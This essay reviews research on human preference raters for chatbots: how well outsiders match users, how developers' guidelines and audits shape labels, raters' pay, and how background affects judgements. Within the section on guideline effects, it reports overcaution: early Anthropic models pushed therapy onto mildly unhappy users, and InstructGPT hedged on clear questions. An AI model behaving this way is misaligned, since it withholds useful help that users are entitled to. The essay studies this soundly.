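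The three outsiders also agreed poorly with each other, and unreliable ratings lower any correlation. Some of the gap between their ratings and the users' is therefore random error that a larger panel would reduce, though the experiment can't show how much of the gap that is.

### Feelings and opinions

What people need from an answer often depends on how they feel, and outsiders are not very good at reading that from text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* collected 729 social media posts from 123 authors, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed or chose "neutral". Six outsiders then labeled each post the same way. Agreement (kappa) between the author and the outsiders' majority vote ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

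Five language models did better overall than people. They found half of the emotions that authors had marked, while people found fewer than a third, and the models' labels were about as likely as people's to be right. But authors had more information than either group. A post can sound cheerful because its author is happy or because they are hiding that they aren't, and even careful reading won't always show which.

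Raters still make many mistakes when they are given a profile of the person. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, showed crowd workers a description of a survey respondent and asked which of two answers that person had given to an opinion question. The majority vote of three workers was right on 63.3% of 300 questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 was right on 62.3%. Workers were right on 71% of the questions they were confident about, but there were only 42 of these.

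These were survey questions rather than requests for help, and such profiles contain mostly demographic facts. As Dong and colleagues point out, you can't tell much about what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. A summary of the person's recent chats, like those Project Lily reviewers sometimes see, might be more useful.

### Completed tasks and satisfied users

Developers increasingly test whether AI agents complete tasks against criteria that someone wrote in advance. This is another way of judging on a user's behalf, and it can miss what the user cared about. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on 74 web browser tasks, such as ordering food or hiring a freelancer. They gave the models each task's original instruction and versions rewritten in the words of four personas, such as a retired person or a busy manager. Average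 task completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the rewritten ones.

After each attempt, the persona rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. Among attempts that met every criterion, only 62.7% of those on the personas' requests received the top rating, compared with 84.1% of those on the original instructions. Personas were also sometimes satisfied with attempts that failed. One persona wanted to confirm a fixed price before an offer went to a freelancer, and the agent stopped before sending it. The agent failed the task but received a 5. Of the cases in which agents lost points, 11.2% were stops the persona had asked for.

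All these users were simulated by a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, which wrote each persona's request, answered the agent's questions and gave the satisfaction rating. The results show that a fixed checklist can overlook requirements that a user adds, but the 62.7% comes from one model's role-play, and real people might be easier or harder to please.

### Chatbot users' own votes

The evidence closest to everyday preference labelling comes from public websites where people compare chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The vote is a first-party label because the visitor wrote the prompt. Several research teams have checked the quality of these votes by having other people judge the same answers.

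The outside raters in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) were graduate students who spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, used PhD students. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers ran the code the models wrote and tried out the results. *BrowserArena* (2025), which covers agents that carry out tasks on websites, used paid crowd workers who spent about a minute on each comparison.

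| Study | Outsiders' match with the user | Outsiders' match with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena* | 73% to 83% | 79% to 90% |
| *VisionArena* | 72% (56% counting ties) | 77% (59% counting ties) |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80% and 86% | 83% |
| *BrowserArena* | 100% (63% counting ties) | 83% (58% counting ties) |

These figures look much better than those for open-ended conversation, and in most of the studies outside raters agreed with users nearly as often as with each other. People don't always make the same choice twice, and the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that even a perfect guesser would match only about 80% of recorded choices, so outside raters shouldn't be judged against 100%.

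Some of the agreement is less impressive than it looks, however. One of the *Chatbot Arena* comparisons set GPT-4-Turbo against the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and users preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time. Ties aside, someone who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading the responses would have matched users at least as often as the two experts, who matched them on 73% and 78% of those pairs. The *BigCodeArena* result is stronger because its kappas of 0.61 and 0.72 already correct for chance agreement. But a rater can learn much of what a program's user would have found out by running it, which is rarely possible with advice.

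The perfect score in *BrowserArena* also calls for caution, because it comes from only 25 tasks and disappears when "tie" counts as an answer. Outside raters and users agreed about which agent did better but disagreed about when a difference was big enough to matter.

The *Chatbot Arena* paper attributes most of the gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The search studies instead count any disagreement with the searcher's label as the outsider's error. Either approach can be reasonable, depending on the request. If someone asks for a train time and votes for an answer with the wrong one, an expert who checks the timetable is a better guide to what they needed than their vote. But if they ask for a poem for their sister, the expert has nothing to look up, so it makes more sense to rely on the user's choice.

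None of these studies quite reproduces a hired rater's situation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are mostly enthusiasts and researchers, whose prompts may be tests rather than real problems. The experts in three of the studies were better qualified than many raters. *BrowserArena* used ordinary crowd workers, but it also paid its users to come up with tasks.

No published study seems to have asked ordinary chatbot users to compare answers to questions from their own lives, then had hired raters judge the same answers under a developer's guidelines. Dong and colleagues came close by having GPT-4 use people's profiles to predict their choices in a dataset of real comparisons between chatbot replies. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time, but they did not have human raters try the same task. OpenAI is well placed to run the missing comparison between users and hired raters because it has collected ratings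 from its users and also pays contractors to review their conversations.

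## What rating guidelines decide and how they are enforced

Ana and Ben had the same instructions but chose different answers to the question about headaches. A developer can reduce such disagreements by deciding some of what raters would otherwise have to guess. If the instructions had put safety before helpfulness, for example, Ana would probably have picked Ben's answer without changing her mind about what the person needed. Written guidelines settle part of what counts as a good answer, and the developer's checks determine what happens to raters who disagree.

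Three developers have described their rating guidelines in enough detail to compare. Ouyang and colleagues include long excerpts from OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early data collection. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the guidelines and the resulting public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, which Nvidia commissioned from two vendors.

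### Gaps in the prompt

OpenAI told raters that a helpful answer deals with the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. But the answer should not make up circumstances the user never mentioned. For example, a polite email reply shouldn't say that the user is busy now but free next weekend unless the user said so. The model can invent details in a letter to Socrates, because anyone who asks for one expects that. If a request was too confusing to answer, asking for clarification counted as helpful.

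The rule about circumstances would have supported Ben's objection that Answer A assumed a desk job. Ana could have replied that OpenAI also wanted answers to be short and clear. The guidelines don't specify how to weigh one kind of helpfulness against another.

Anthropic mostly let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for the lack of close checking. But it also gave them longer instructions with worked examples, which explained that someone describing a difficult personal situation might want empathy, while someone with a practical request would just want a concise response. In one example, a person with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. A reply that calls the pets cute and asks for a description is friendly but unhelpful, because the assistant doesn't need the description. The raters had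 written the prompts, so they could also consider what they wanted from a reply.

Nvidia gave its raters much longer instructions. Raters could mark an answer down for ignoring an ambiguity only if that made the answer confusing or misleading, and not if the answer followed a natural reading of the prompt. They could also assume that the conversation would continue, so a clarifying question might be the best reply.

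In one example, Nvidia told raters they could reasonably assume that the user was fluent in English. If someone wrote in Chinese, an answer in English might therefore lose two points for clarity, while an answer in Japanese might lose four. Someone who reads only Chinese couldn't use either answer, and a Chinese-speaking rater may know many people like that, but would have to ignore this to follow the example.

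Written rules can't cover every case, so OpenAI and Anthropic also discussed difficult ones with raters in group chats. This makes raters more consistent, but the researchers who answer their questions haven't met the users either. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project as its researchers worked out what they wanted to measure, and Project Lily's reviewers have complained about similar changes. A rater may therefore judge the same answer differently a few months later without having learned anything new about users.

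### Which quality comes first

OpenAI told the raters who labeled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because its researchers really cared about these. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting safety first in training would have meant teaching the model when to refuse, which involved difficult decisions that they left for later.

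The evaluation guidelines allowed raters to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as therapy, medical advice or legal advice. The headache question is medical, so this exception would not apply. If Ana thought Answer B was safer, she would have had to choose it in the evaluation, though she could have chosen A for the same person's question when labelling the training data.

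For borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This question is easier than guessing what a stranger needs, but it leads raters to judge by their own needs instead of the user's. A confident cook rating answers to a beginner's question about boiling an egg might choose one too brief for the beginner to follow.

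Nvidia's raters had to rank answers by overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. They were supposed to judge mistakes by how serious they were rather than how many there were. If the user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England but gets the date and city right. Length and complexity mattered only if answers were otherwise tied, in which case raters were to slightly prefer the shorter one. That preference won't suit every user, since dissatisfied users in Chu and colleagues' study of search conversations complained more often that replies were too short than that they were too long.

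*Example RLHF guidelines*, from the staffing company Mercor, ranks helpfulness above accuracy and accuracy above harmlessness, which is close to the order OpenAI used for training. It also asks raters to explain any trade-off they make. A rater who works for several clients might have to reverse their priorities when moving between projects.

Rating instructions can have unintended effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When a user asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there were too many unpredictable factors to know, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this by collecting new labels without that instruction.

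Many of Anthropic's early models also recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest unhappiness. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The problem arose partly from how they collected data on harm. They asked raters to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose the *more* harmful of two replies, so the conversation kept getting worse. They later recommended that other developers have raters mostly choose the better reply.

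### Prompts that raters skip

Under Nvidia's guidelines, raters had to flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, such as a question from someone who feels depressed or asks which shares to buy. They would therefore have skipped the headache question. They also had to skip requests for unsafe content, whatever the user's purpose, such as one from a novelist whose hero must build a bomb to escape from prison.

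Nvidia has good reasons for this. A rater without medical training may prefer a dangerous answer because it sounds sympathetic, and the dataset is public. But the dataset contains few, if any, judgements about what people need when they ask about their health or debts, and these people may have more at stake than those who want a slogan. A developer who trains a reward model on it must get those judgements elsewhere or hope the model extrapolates well.

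OpenAI kept more of the difficult prompts. Its raters skipped a prompt when the task was very unclear or they lacked the expertise to judge it. In one set of test prompts, they marked the user's intent as unclear 7.9% of the time.

Mercor's sample guidelines avoid unclear prompts by having raters write their own. Each prompt should have a clear purpose, correct spelling and all the context the model needs. Few real users write like this, so raters who judge only such prompts get little practice at inferring what a user left unsaid.

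### How often raters agreed

The three projects report agreement in ways that make their figures hard to compare.

| Project | Whose judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Raters who had passed a screening test, with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Raters who had not taken the test, with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic | Raters with researchers | about 63% |
| HelpSteer3 | Raters with each other, after filtering | weighted kappa 0.89 |

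OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with each other more often than its screened raters did, and the difference was larger than the margins of error would explain. These figures therefore provide no evidence that screening applicants made raters more alike. The screening test may have selected people who noticed more in an answer and so had more to disagree about, or one group may have been given answers that were harder to judge.

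Bai and colleagues describe the 63% agreement between researchers and raters, measured on about 320 comparisons, as poor. However, the raters had written the prompts, so a researcher who disagreed with a rater about which reply was more helpful was guessing what someone else wanted. If Anthropic had dismissed raters for disagreeing, it might have lost some good judges of their own requests. But the raters also made mistakes. They often chose replies containing web addresses that didn't work, even though the longer instructions warned them that the model invented such links.

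Nvidia's 0.89 is far higher than the other figures, partly because of how its researchers calculated it. They used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which gives much less weight to a small disagreement about how much better an answer is than to a disagreement about which answer is better. They also filtered the labels first. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept only the three scores closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

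Suppose five people score a pair −2, −2, 2, 2 and 3. Two of them think the first response is clearly better and three prefer the second. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 3, which average 2.33 and round to 2. The dataset then records that the second response is better, based on three raters who nearly agree, and omits the other two scores. Discarding those scores makes sense if the two raters were careless, but if they read the prompt in a different but reasonable way, the filter has removed evidence that users might want different things.

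### Changing the question

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the effect of different instructions and rating screens on labels needed more study. *Safe RLHF* (2023) offers a fairly direct comparison of two ways to ask for ratings. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference between two answers, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. They also agreed with the researchers more often when they judged them separately.

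Separate questions probably help because people can agree on how helpful and how safe an answer is and still weigh the two qualities differently. Ana might readily accept that Ben's answer is safer, but she disputes whether the extra safety is worth the delay in getting practical advice. With separate labels, she doesn't have to decide that. In *Safe RLHF*, the developers set the balance between helpfulness and safety during training, so the split moved the hardest part of the judgement from raters to developers and gave users no more say in it.

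The form of raters' feedback also matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compared asking only which answer was better with asking how much better it was. Models trained with the richer feedback scored higher on benchmarks and in preference ratings. This makes sense because a simple choice gives a trivial improvement in wording the same weight as the correction of a dangerous error.

How strongly raters say they prefer a response may depend partly on who trained them. Nvidia used the same six-point scale with both its vendors. Raters at Scale AI, who judged general, scientific and coding tasks, tended to rate one response "better" than the other. Raters at Translated, who judged tasks in languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues think Scale AI may have taught its raters, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements. They also note that the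 multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses more alike in quality. Because the vendors handled different tasks, the data can't separate the two explanations. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn that users care less about quality when they write in a language other than English, such as Korean.

A rater can score each answer alone instead of comparing two. *AIR* (2025) tested both methods with a language model as the rater, then trained other models on its labels. Training on single scores led to an average of 42.66 over five benchmarks, compared with 41.70 for pairwise choices. Adding guidelines to the pairwise task lowered the average to 41.19, while adding both guidelines and explanations raised it slightly, to 41.93. All four versions improved on the starting model's 34.03, so having labels mattered far more than how the rater produced them. The results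 may differ for human raters, because someone who scores hundreds of answers a week can become stricter or more lenient without noticing, and comparing answers directly protects against that.

Developers can also influence people to give answers that fit the formula used to interpret them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that screen design and other interventions can do this. In the experiments, people chose between sequences of actions rather than chatbot replies, but the results suggest that a clean set of labels may partly reflect how the developer posed the question.

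### When principles conflict

However long the guidelines are, raters have to use their own judgement when two instructions conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this discretion and compares it with the discretion judges have when they apply the law.

Researchers started with 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", which an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, had used as its starting set. For each pair of answers in two public datasets, they used GPT-4o to label which answer each principle favoured, if either. The result was a consensus if at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, a conflict if principles favoured different answers, and indifference if no principle favoured either. In a conflict, for example, a principle about helpfulness may favour "take an aspirin" while a principle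 about referring people to experts favours "see a doctor".

Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues then measured how often each principle won:

supremacy of *c* over *d* = (conflicts between *c* and *d* in which the rater sided with *c*) / (all conflicts between *c* and *d*)

If helpfulness and referral to experts conflicted in 40 pairs and raters took the helpful answer in 30, helpfulness would have a supremacy of 0.75. In Anthropic's data on harmlessness, raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle won every time. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech. The low priority of helpfulness is unsurprising, because Anthropic had asked these raters about harm.

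When the principles agreed on which response was better, human labels went against them in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. In a dataset from Peking University (PKU), the figure was 14.4% for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call choices that go against such a consensus arbitrary.

That is too harsh on at least some of the raters. Anthropic's raters had never seen the 21 principles, so they can't have been disobeying them. The consensus was also GPT-4o's opinion, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked other language models to choose, DeepSeek-V3 went against the consensus in 15.6% of the Anthropic pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%, which suggests that GPT-4o was sometimes the outlier. GPT-4o went against it in less than 1%, as expected, since the consensus came from its own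 judgments. A rater may also know something that no general principle captures, such as that a person who writes in a certain way is joking.

A more serious weakness is that preference labels come without the reasons a judge would give. A higher court can overturn a judge's decision, but once a label has helped to train a model, it affects conversations that nobody reviews.

Nvidia partly fixed this by requiring raters to write a justification of 10 to 50 words for each preference. Raters had to begin with a set phrase naming the better response and avoid expressions such as "I think that". Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for keywords. About half contained a word related to correctness, about half a word related to clarity, and 31.2% a word related to length. Only 16.5% contained a word such as "helpful" or "useful", compared with 39.2% in an earlier dataset whose raters wrote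 more than twice as much.

A keyword search misses a lot, because a rater can describe what a user needs without using the word "helpful". Still, raters who write a sentence or two in a fixed format probably write more about the answer than about the person who asked. For coding tasks, Nvidia had told raters to check that programs contained enough explanatory comments. In those tasks, 38.0% of justifications mentioned length, compared with 31.3% for general tasks, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to that instruction. If they are right, some of the reasons raters gave repeated Nvidia's instructions.

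### Entry tests

OpenAI tested applicants before it hired them to label training data. It compared their judgements with its researchers' on two tasks, spotting sensitive text and ranking answers. It also graded the replies they wrote to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The hiring decision was subjective, but the researchers looked for about 75% agreement on each task and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

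Such a test removes careless applicants, since someone who chose at random between two answers would match the researchers only about half the time. It can also remove good ones. Suppose the researchers pick the answer users want in 70% of pairs. An applicant who always picked the answer users want would match the researchers on only 70% and fall below the cutoff, while an applicant who made the same choices as the researchers, mistakes included, would score 100%. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats the cutoff as a sign that OpenAI wanted raters to extend its designers' own judgement, which raises the question of whose views the ratings represent.

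### Gold labels and audits

After hiring, many developers keep checking raters with gold labels. Bai and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers carefully judge a small set of examples, mix them into everyone's work, and compare each rater's answers with the researchers' answers and those of other raters. This gives raters a reason to move towards the gold labels and beginners a reason to copy experienced colleagues.

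The method works well when the gold label records a fact, such as whether a web address exists, but when the label records a researcher's guess about a user, a rater scores best by predicting that guess. If Ana has twice lost marks for choosing answers without medical warnings, she will probably choose B next time, even if she still believes that the person with the headaches wants practical tips. The developer will then take her label as further evidence that users want warnings.

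Anthropic found it hard to apply these checks to open-ended conversations. It had raters review each other's choices, but agreement between raters was a poor guide to quality. The better reply was harder to identify in more sophisticated conversations, so people who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores. Paying raters by agreement would have encouraged them to ask easier questions. Anthropic instead looked at the writing of about 20 people who had produced roughly 80% of its data, assuming that those who wrote interesting conversations would also judge replies well.

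Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show mathematically why checking preferences against an expert is so inefficient. In their model, a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If a careful rater would choose the first answer with probability *p* and the expert would choose it with probability *q*, the chance that the rater and the expert agree is

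1/2 + 2η(*p* − 1/2)(*q* − 1/2).

For an easy pair, *p* and *q* might both be 0.95. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who always tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. About a dozen checks would usually be enough to tell them apart. For a close pair, *p* and *q* might both be 0.6. The careful rater then agrees with the expert only 52% of the time, so telling the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take nearly 7,000 checks.

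Real datasets fall between these extremes. For three of the four that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed about 100 to 500 checked labels per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to redo a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this could hire the experts as raters instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

Liu and colleagues propose giving raters some pairs twice and checking whether they make the same choice. This needs no expert and doesn't penalise a careful rater for having unusual opinions. It assumes that careful people rarely change their minds, but the people retested in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often didn't repeat their choice when their preference had been slight. A rater can also pass every time without thinking about users, by always picking the longer answer.

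Removing inconsistent raters can change preference data a great deal. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority view of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistent raters' errors leaned in a particular direction, so removing them affected the averages more than removing random noise should have. The developer's rule about whom to exclude can therefore determine whether the data shows something as harmful, even if nobody intended that.

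### Time, pay and loss of work

Nvidia's raters had to score two responses on five scales, write up to 250 words about each, and then rank them and justify the ranking. Doing this properly takes a while, and much of the industry measures how long raters take.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes what this is like for workers in the United States. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the report calls for collective bargaining. Between April and July 2025, the researchers surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Participants included content moderators and search raters as well as people who rate chatbots.

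Some employers give each task an average estimated time. More than half of the workers who had such targets said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained to do.

Hurrying probably makes only some of a rater's judgements worse. Anyone can see at a glance that an answer is neatly formatted or that it ignores a request for five items. It takes longer to work out who might have sent the prompt, or to check whether a medicine is safe for that person, and a rater who skips this step usually goes unnoticed because nobody else knows the user either. Time targets may therefore lead raters to focus on qualities that a checker can also see quickly.

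Workers in the survey earned a median of $15 an hour, far below the $50 or more that Project Lily reportedly pays. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who worked the median 29 paid hours and waited another eight without pay would earn $11.76 an hour overall, and would have good reason to accept a task they didn't understand.

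How companies calculate pay can also affect how raters work. Anthropic paid its Upwork raters by the hour and its Amazon Mechanical Turk raters by the task. Bai and colleagues noticed that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations. Anthropic tried to keep pay well above California's minimum wage and raised the rate when a slower model made tasks take longer, but it still found high-quality conversations easier to encourage with hourly pay.

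Bonuses can reward careful work if the company can measure it. Liu and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In their model, both schemes get closer to the ideal as the company checks more labels, but rising pay does so faster. Quadrupling the checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size with rising pay, and only to a little under half with the fixed bonus. But the model treats quality as the care a rater takes. If the company instead measures agreement with a checker, a better bonus scheme will make raters work harder at predicting the checker's answers.

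Raters who can easily lose their work have the most reason to do this. Respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and roughly a fifth were independent contractors, who lack many of an employee's legal protections. "We're replaceable," one worker on Google projects told the interviewers. Such a rater may not want to dispute a gold label, even when they are sure it is wrong about what the user needs.

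The vendors describe better conditions. Scale AI, which employed many of the people in the union's survey, told Nvidia's researchers that it bases pay on skill and local living costs and has specialists for pay disputes and an anonymous hotline. Another vendor, Translated, said that active raters earn at least their local minimum wage. Outside groups can also inspect vendors. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford, scored the annotation company Appen and reported changes the company made.

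Translated also lets raters appeal against bad reviews and disciplinary decisions. This could protect raters' incomes and their honest guesses about users, but only if whoever hears the appeal is willing to consider that the rater, not the checker, understood the user.

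## Whether a rater's background changes the judgement

A rater who has something in common with a user, such as a religion, a native language or a long illness, may understand that user better than a checker does. To make use of this, a developer would need to know who its raters are and whether people from different backgrounds judge answers differently.

### Who the raters are

OpenAI's published survey of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT is small and now old. Ouyang and colleagues sent a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire to their contractors, and 19 of about 40 replied. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree. The percentages for nationality correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. The raters may well have included nobody of the same generation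 as a retired person asking InstructGPT about a pension, though the people who didn't reply could have been older.

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 21 raters answered a similar survey and were more likely to be White and American than the InstructGPT raters. The mix of raters seems to have changed a lot within two years, so the InstructGPT survey is a poor guide to who rates answers for ChatGPT today.

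Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked applicants which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to judge. An applicant can feel able to judge a group's sensitive topics without belonging to the group or knowing it well.

Outsiders know little about the raters that companies use now. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, write that most model providers depend heavily on human feedback but are not very open about the process. Public projects don't always record raters' backgrounds. The French government runs a website where people compare chatbots in French, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes optional background questions only as a possible future addition. Asking for less protects users' privacy but prevents researchers from knowing whose preferences they have collected.

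### Datasets that link judgements to people

To study the effect of background, researchers have recruited their own participants and published the judgements with details about who made them. Google researchers built DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*), a team led from Oxford built PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), and Meta built Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

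| Dataset | Who took part | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 104 people in the US, after quality checks | Whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe; everyone judged all of them |
| DICES-990 | 160 people in the US and India, after quality checks | Whether 990 conversations were safe, with 60 to 70 people judging each |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations that the participants held themselves |
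| Community Alignment | People in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons between answers |

PRISM covers the most countries, but not in much depth. Kirk and colleagues wanted samples that matched the British and American censuses on age, sex and ethnicity, which required at least 300 people from each country. That left about 900 people for 33 other countries, or fewer than 30 per country on average. All of them spoke English and did online tasks for pay. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans White, Western and educated.

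Later projects have tried to collect more data from each country. Meta balanced its Community Alignment samples by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. The part of that dataset in which people wrote their own prompts has about 54,000 rows for India and 33,000 for Brazil. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset about values, has around 18,000 for each.

In PRISM, participants scored answers to their own messages on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave them no guidelines about what a good answer was. These are first-party labels, so they show what people from different backgrounds want for themselves. A hired rater, by contrast, is supposed to set personal taste aside and follow instructions, which probably makes background matter less. None of these datasets shows whether a shared background helps a rater guess what somebody else needs.

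### Harm and offence

Researchers have found the clearest group differences in judgements of what is harmful or offensive. In the DICES conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as dangerous content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" judgement. About a third of all judgements were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe".

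Aroyo and colleagues measured how much raters of the same ethnic group agreed with one another. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when the researchers measured the share of each group that chose its most popular answer. Kappa and raw percentages can diverge in the same way. Only 13 raters were multiracial, so although they made thousands of judgements, one unusual person would account for a thirteenth of the group's data.

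A rater's job also made a difference. Google's own safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee evaluations, labelled the same 350 conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30% the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. A developer that treats the expert's label as correct will mark most of its raters wrong on about a third of these conversations.

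For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers on five scales, including toxicity and helpfulness. Each person rated five answers that a model without safety training had given to prompts about gender. With other characteristics held constant, men rated the answers as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating rather than differences in average scores.

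People may judge harm differently because an insult affects some of them more directly. Aroyo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues, in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters who belonged to neither group. Differences between broader groups are less reliable. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reports that Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant differences between men's and women's labels on four language tasks.

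### Helpfulness

There is less evidence about helpfulness, and it is mixed. In Ali and colleagues' study, gender, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on helpfulness ratings, but age did. People aged 51 to 60 rated answers as about 41% less helpful than the youngest group did. But many of the prompts came from collections designed to expose bias or provoke bad behaviour, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people of different ages would judge a recipe or a cover letter.

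Two studies found little or no effect of background on related judgements. *Mind the Style* (2026) found no significant difference between men and women in how a chatbot's friendly or direct style affected their satisfaction or success at a task. Women seemed to benefit somewhat more from friendliness, but the study was not designed to detect a difference of that size. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose the better of two actions. Across about 23,000 judgements, demographic groups were about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait.

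PRISM offers more evidence that background matters. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' scores, one of Google's models fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings based on any 100 people varied considerably. People also asked about different things. Older participants discussed travel and elections more than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. A model could therefore rank lower in one region because people there asked harder questions. But people still gave different scores when they asked essentially the same thing, such as whether God exists.

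Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if one group chose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from a group, picked the model those people rated highest, and looked at how other participants had rated it. In the American sample, groups of only men tended to choose a model that the whole population liked less than the one chosen by 100 representative people. Groups of only White people chose a model that the population liked slightly more on average, but that non-White participants liked less.

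No model in the simulation suited most people. Participants saw up to four answers to their opening message, and even the most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the time.

### Answers that are too alike

Background can affect a rater's choice only if the answers differ in a way that matters to people from that background. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person might want comfort that draws on their faith, and another a secular reply about giving grief time. If every answer shown is secular, a religious rater and an atheist may both choose the best-written one, and a researcher would conclude that religion made no difference.

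To see how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues used two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual freedom. For each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, they wrote answers covering both ends of a scale and the middle. The polling company YouGov then showed 20 of these prompts to each of 15,000 people in five countries.

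Preferences varied widely within every country. Most people favoured a balance, but a substantial minority preferred each combination of values. A developer that hired raters in both India and the US would therefore still have to consider which Indians and which Americans it hired.

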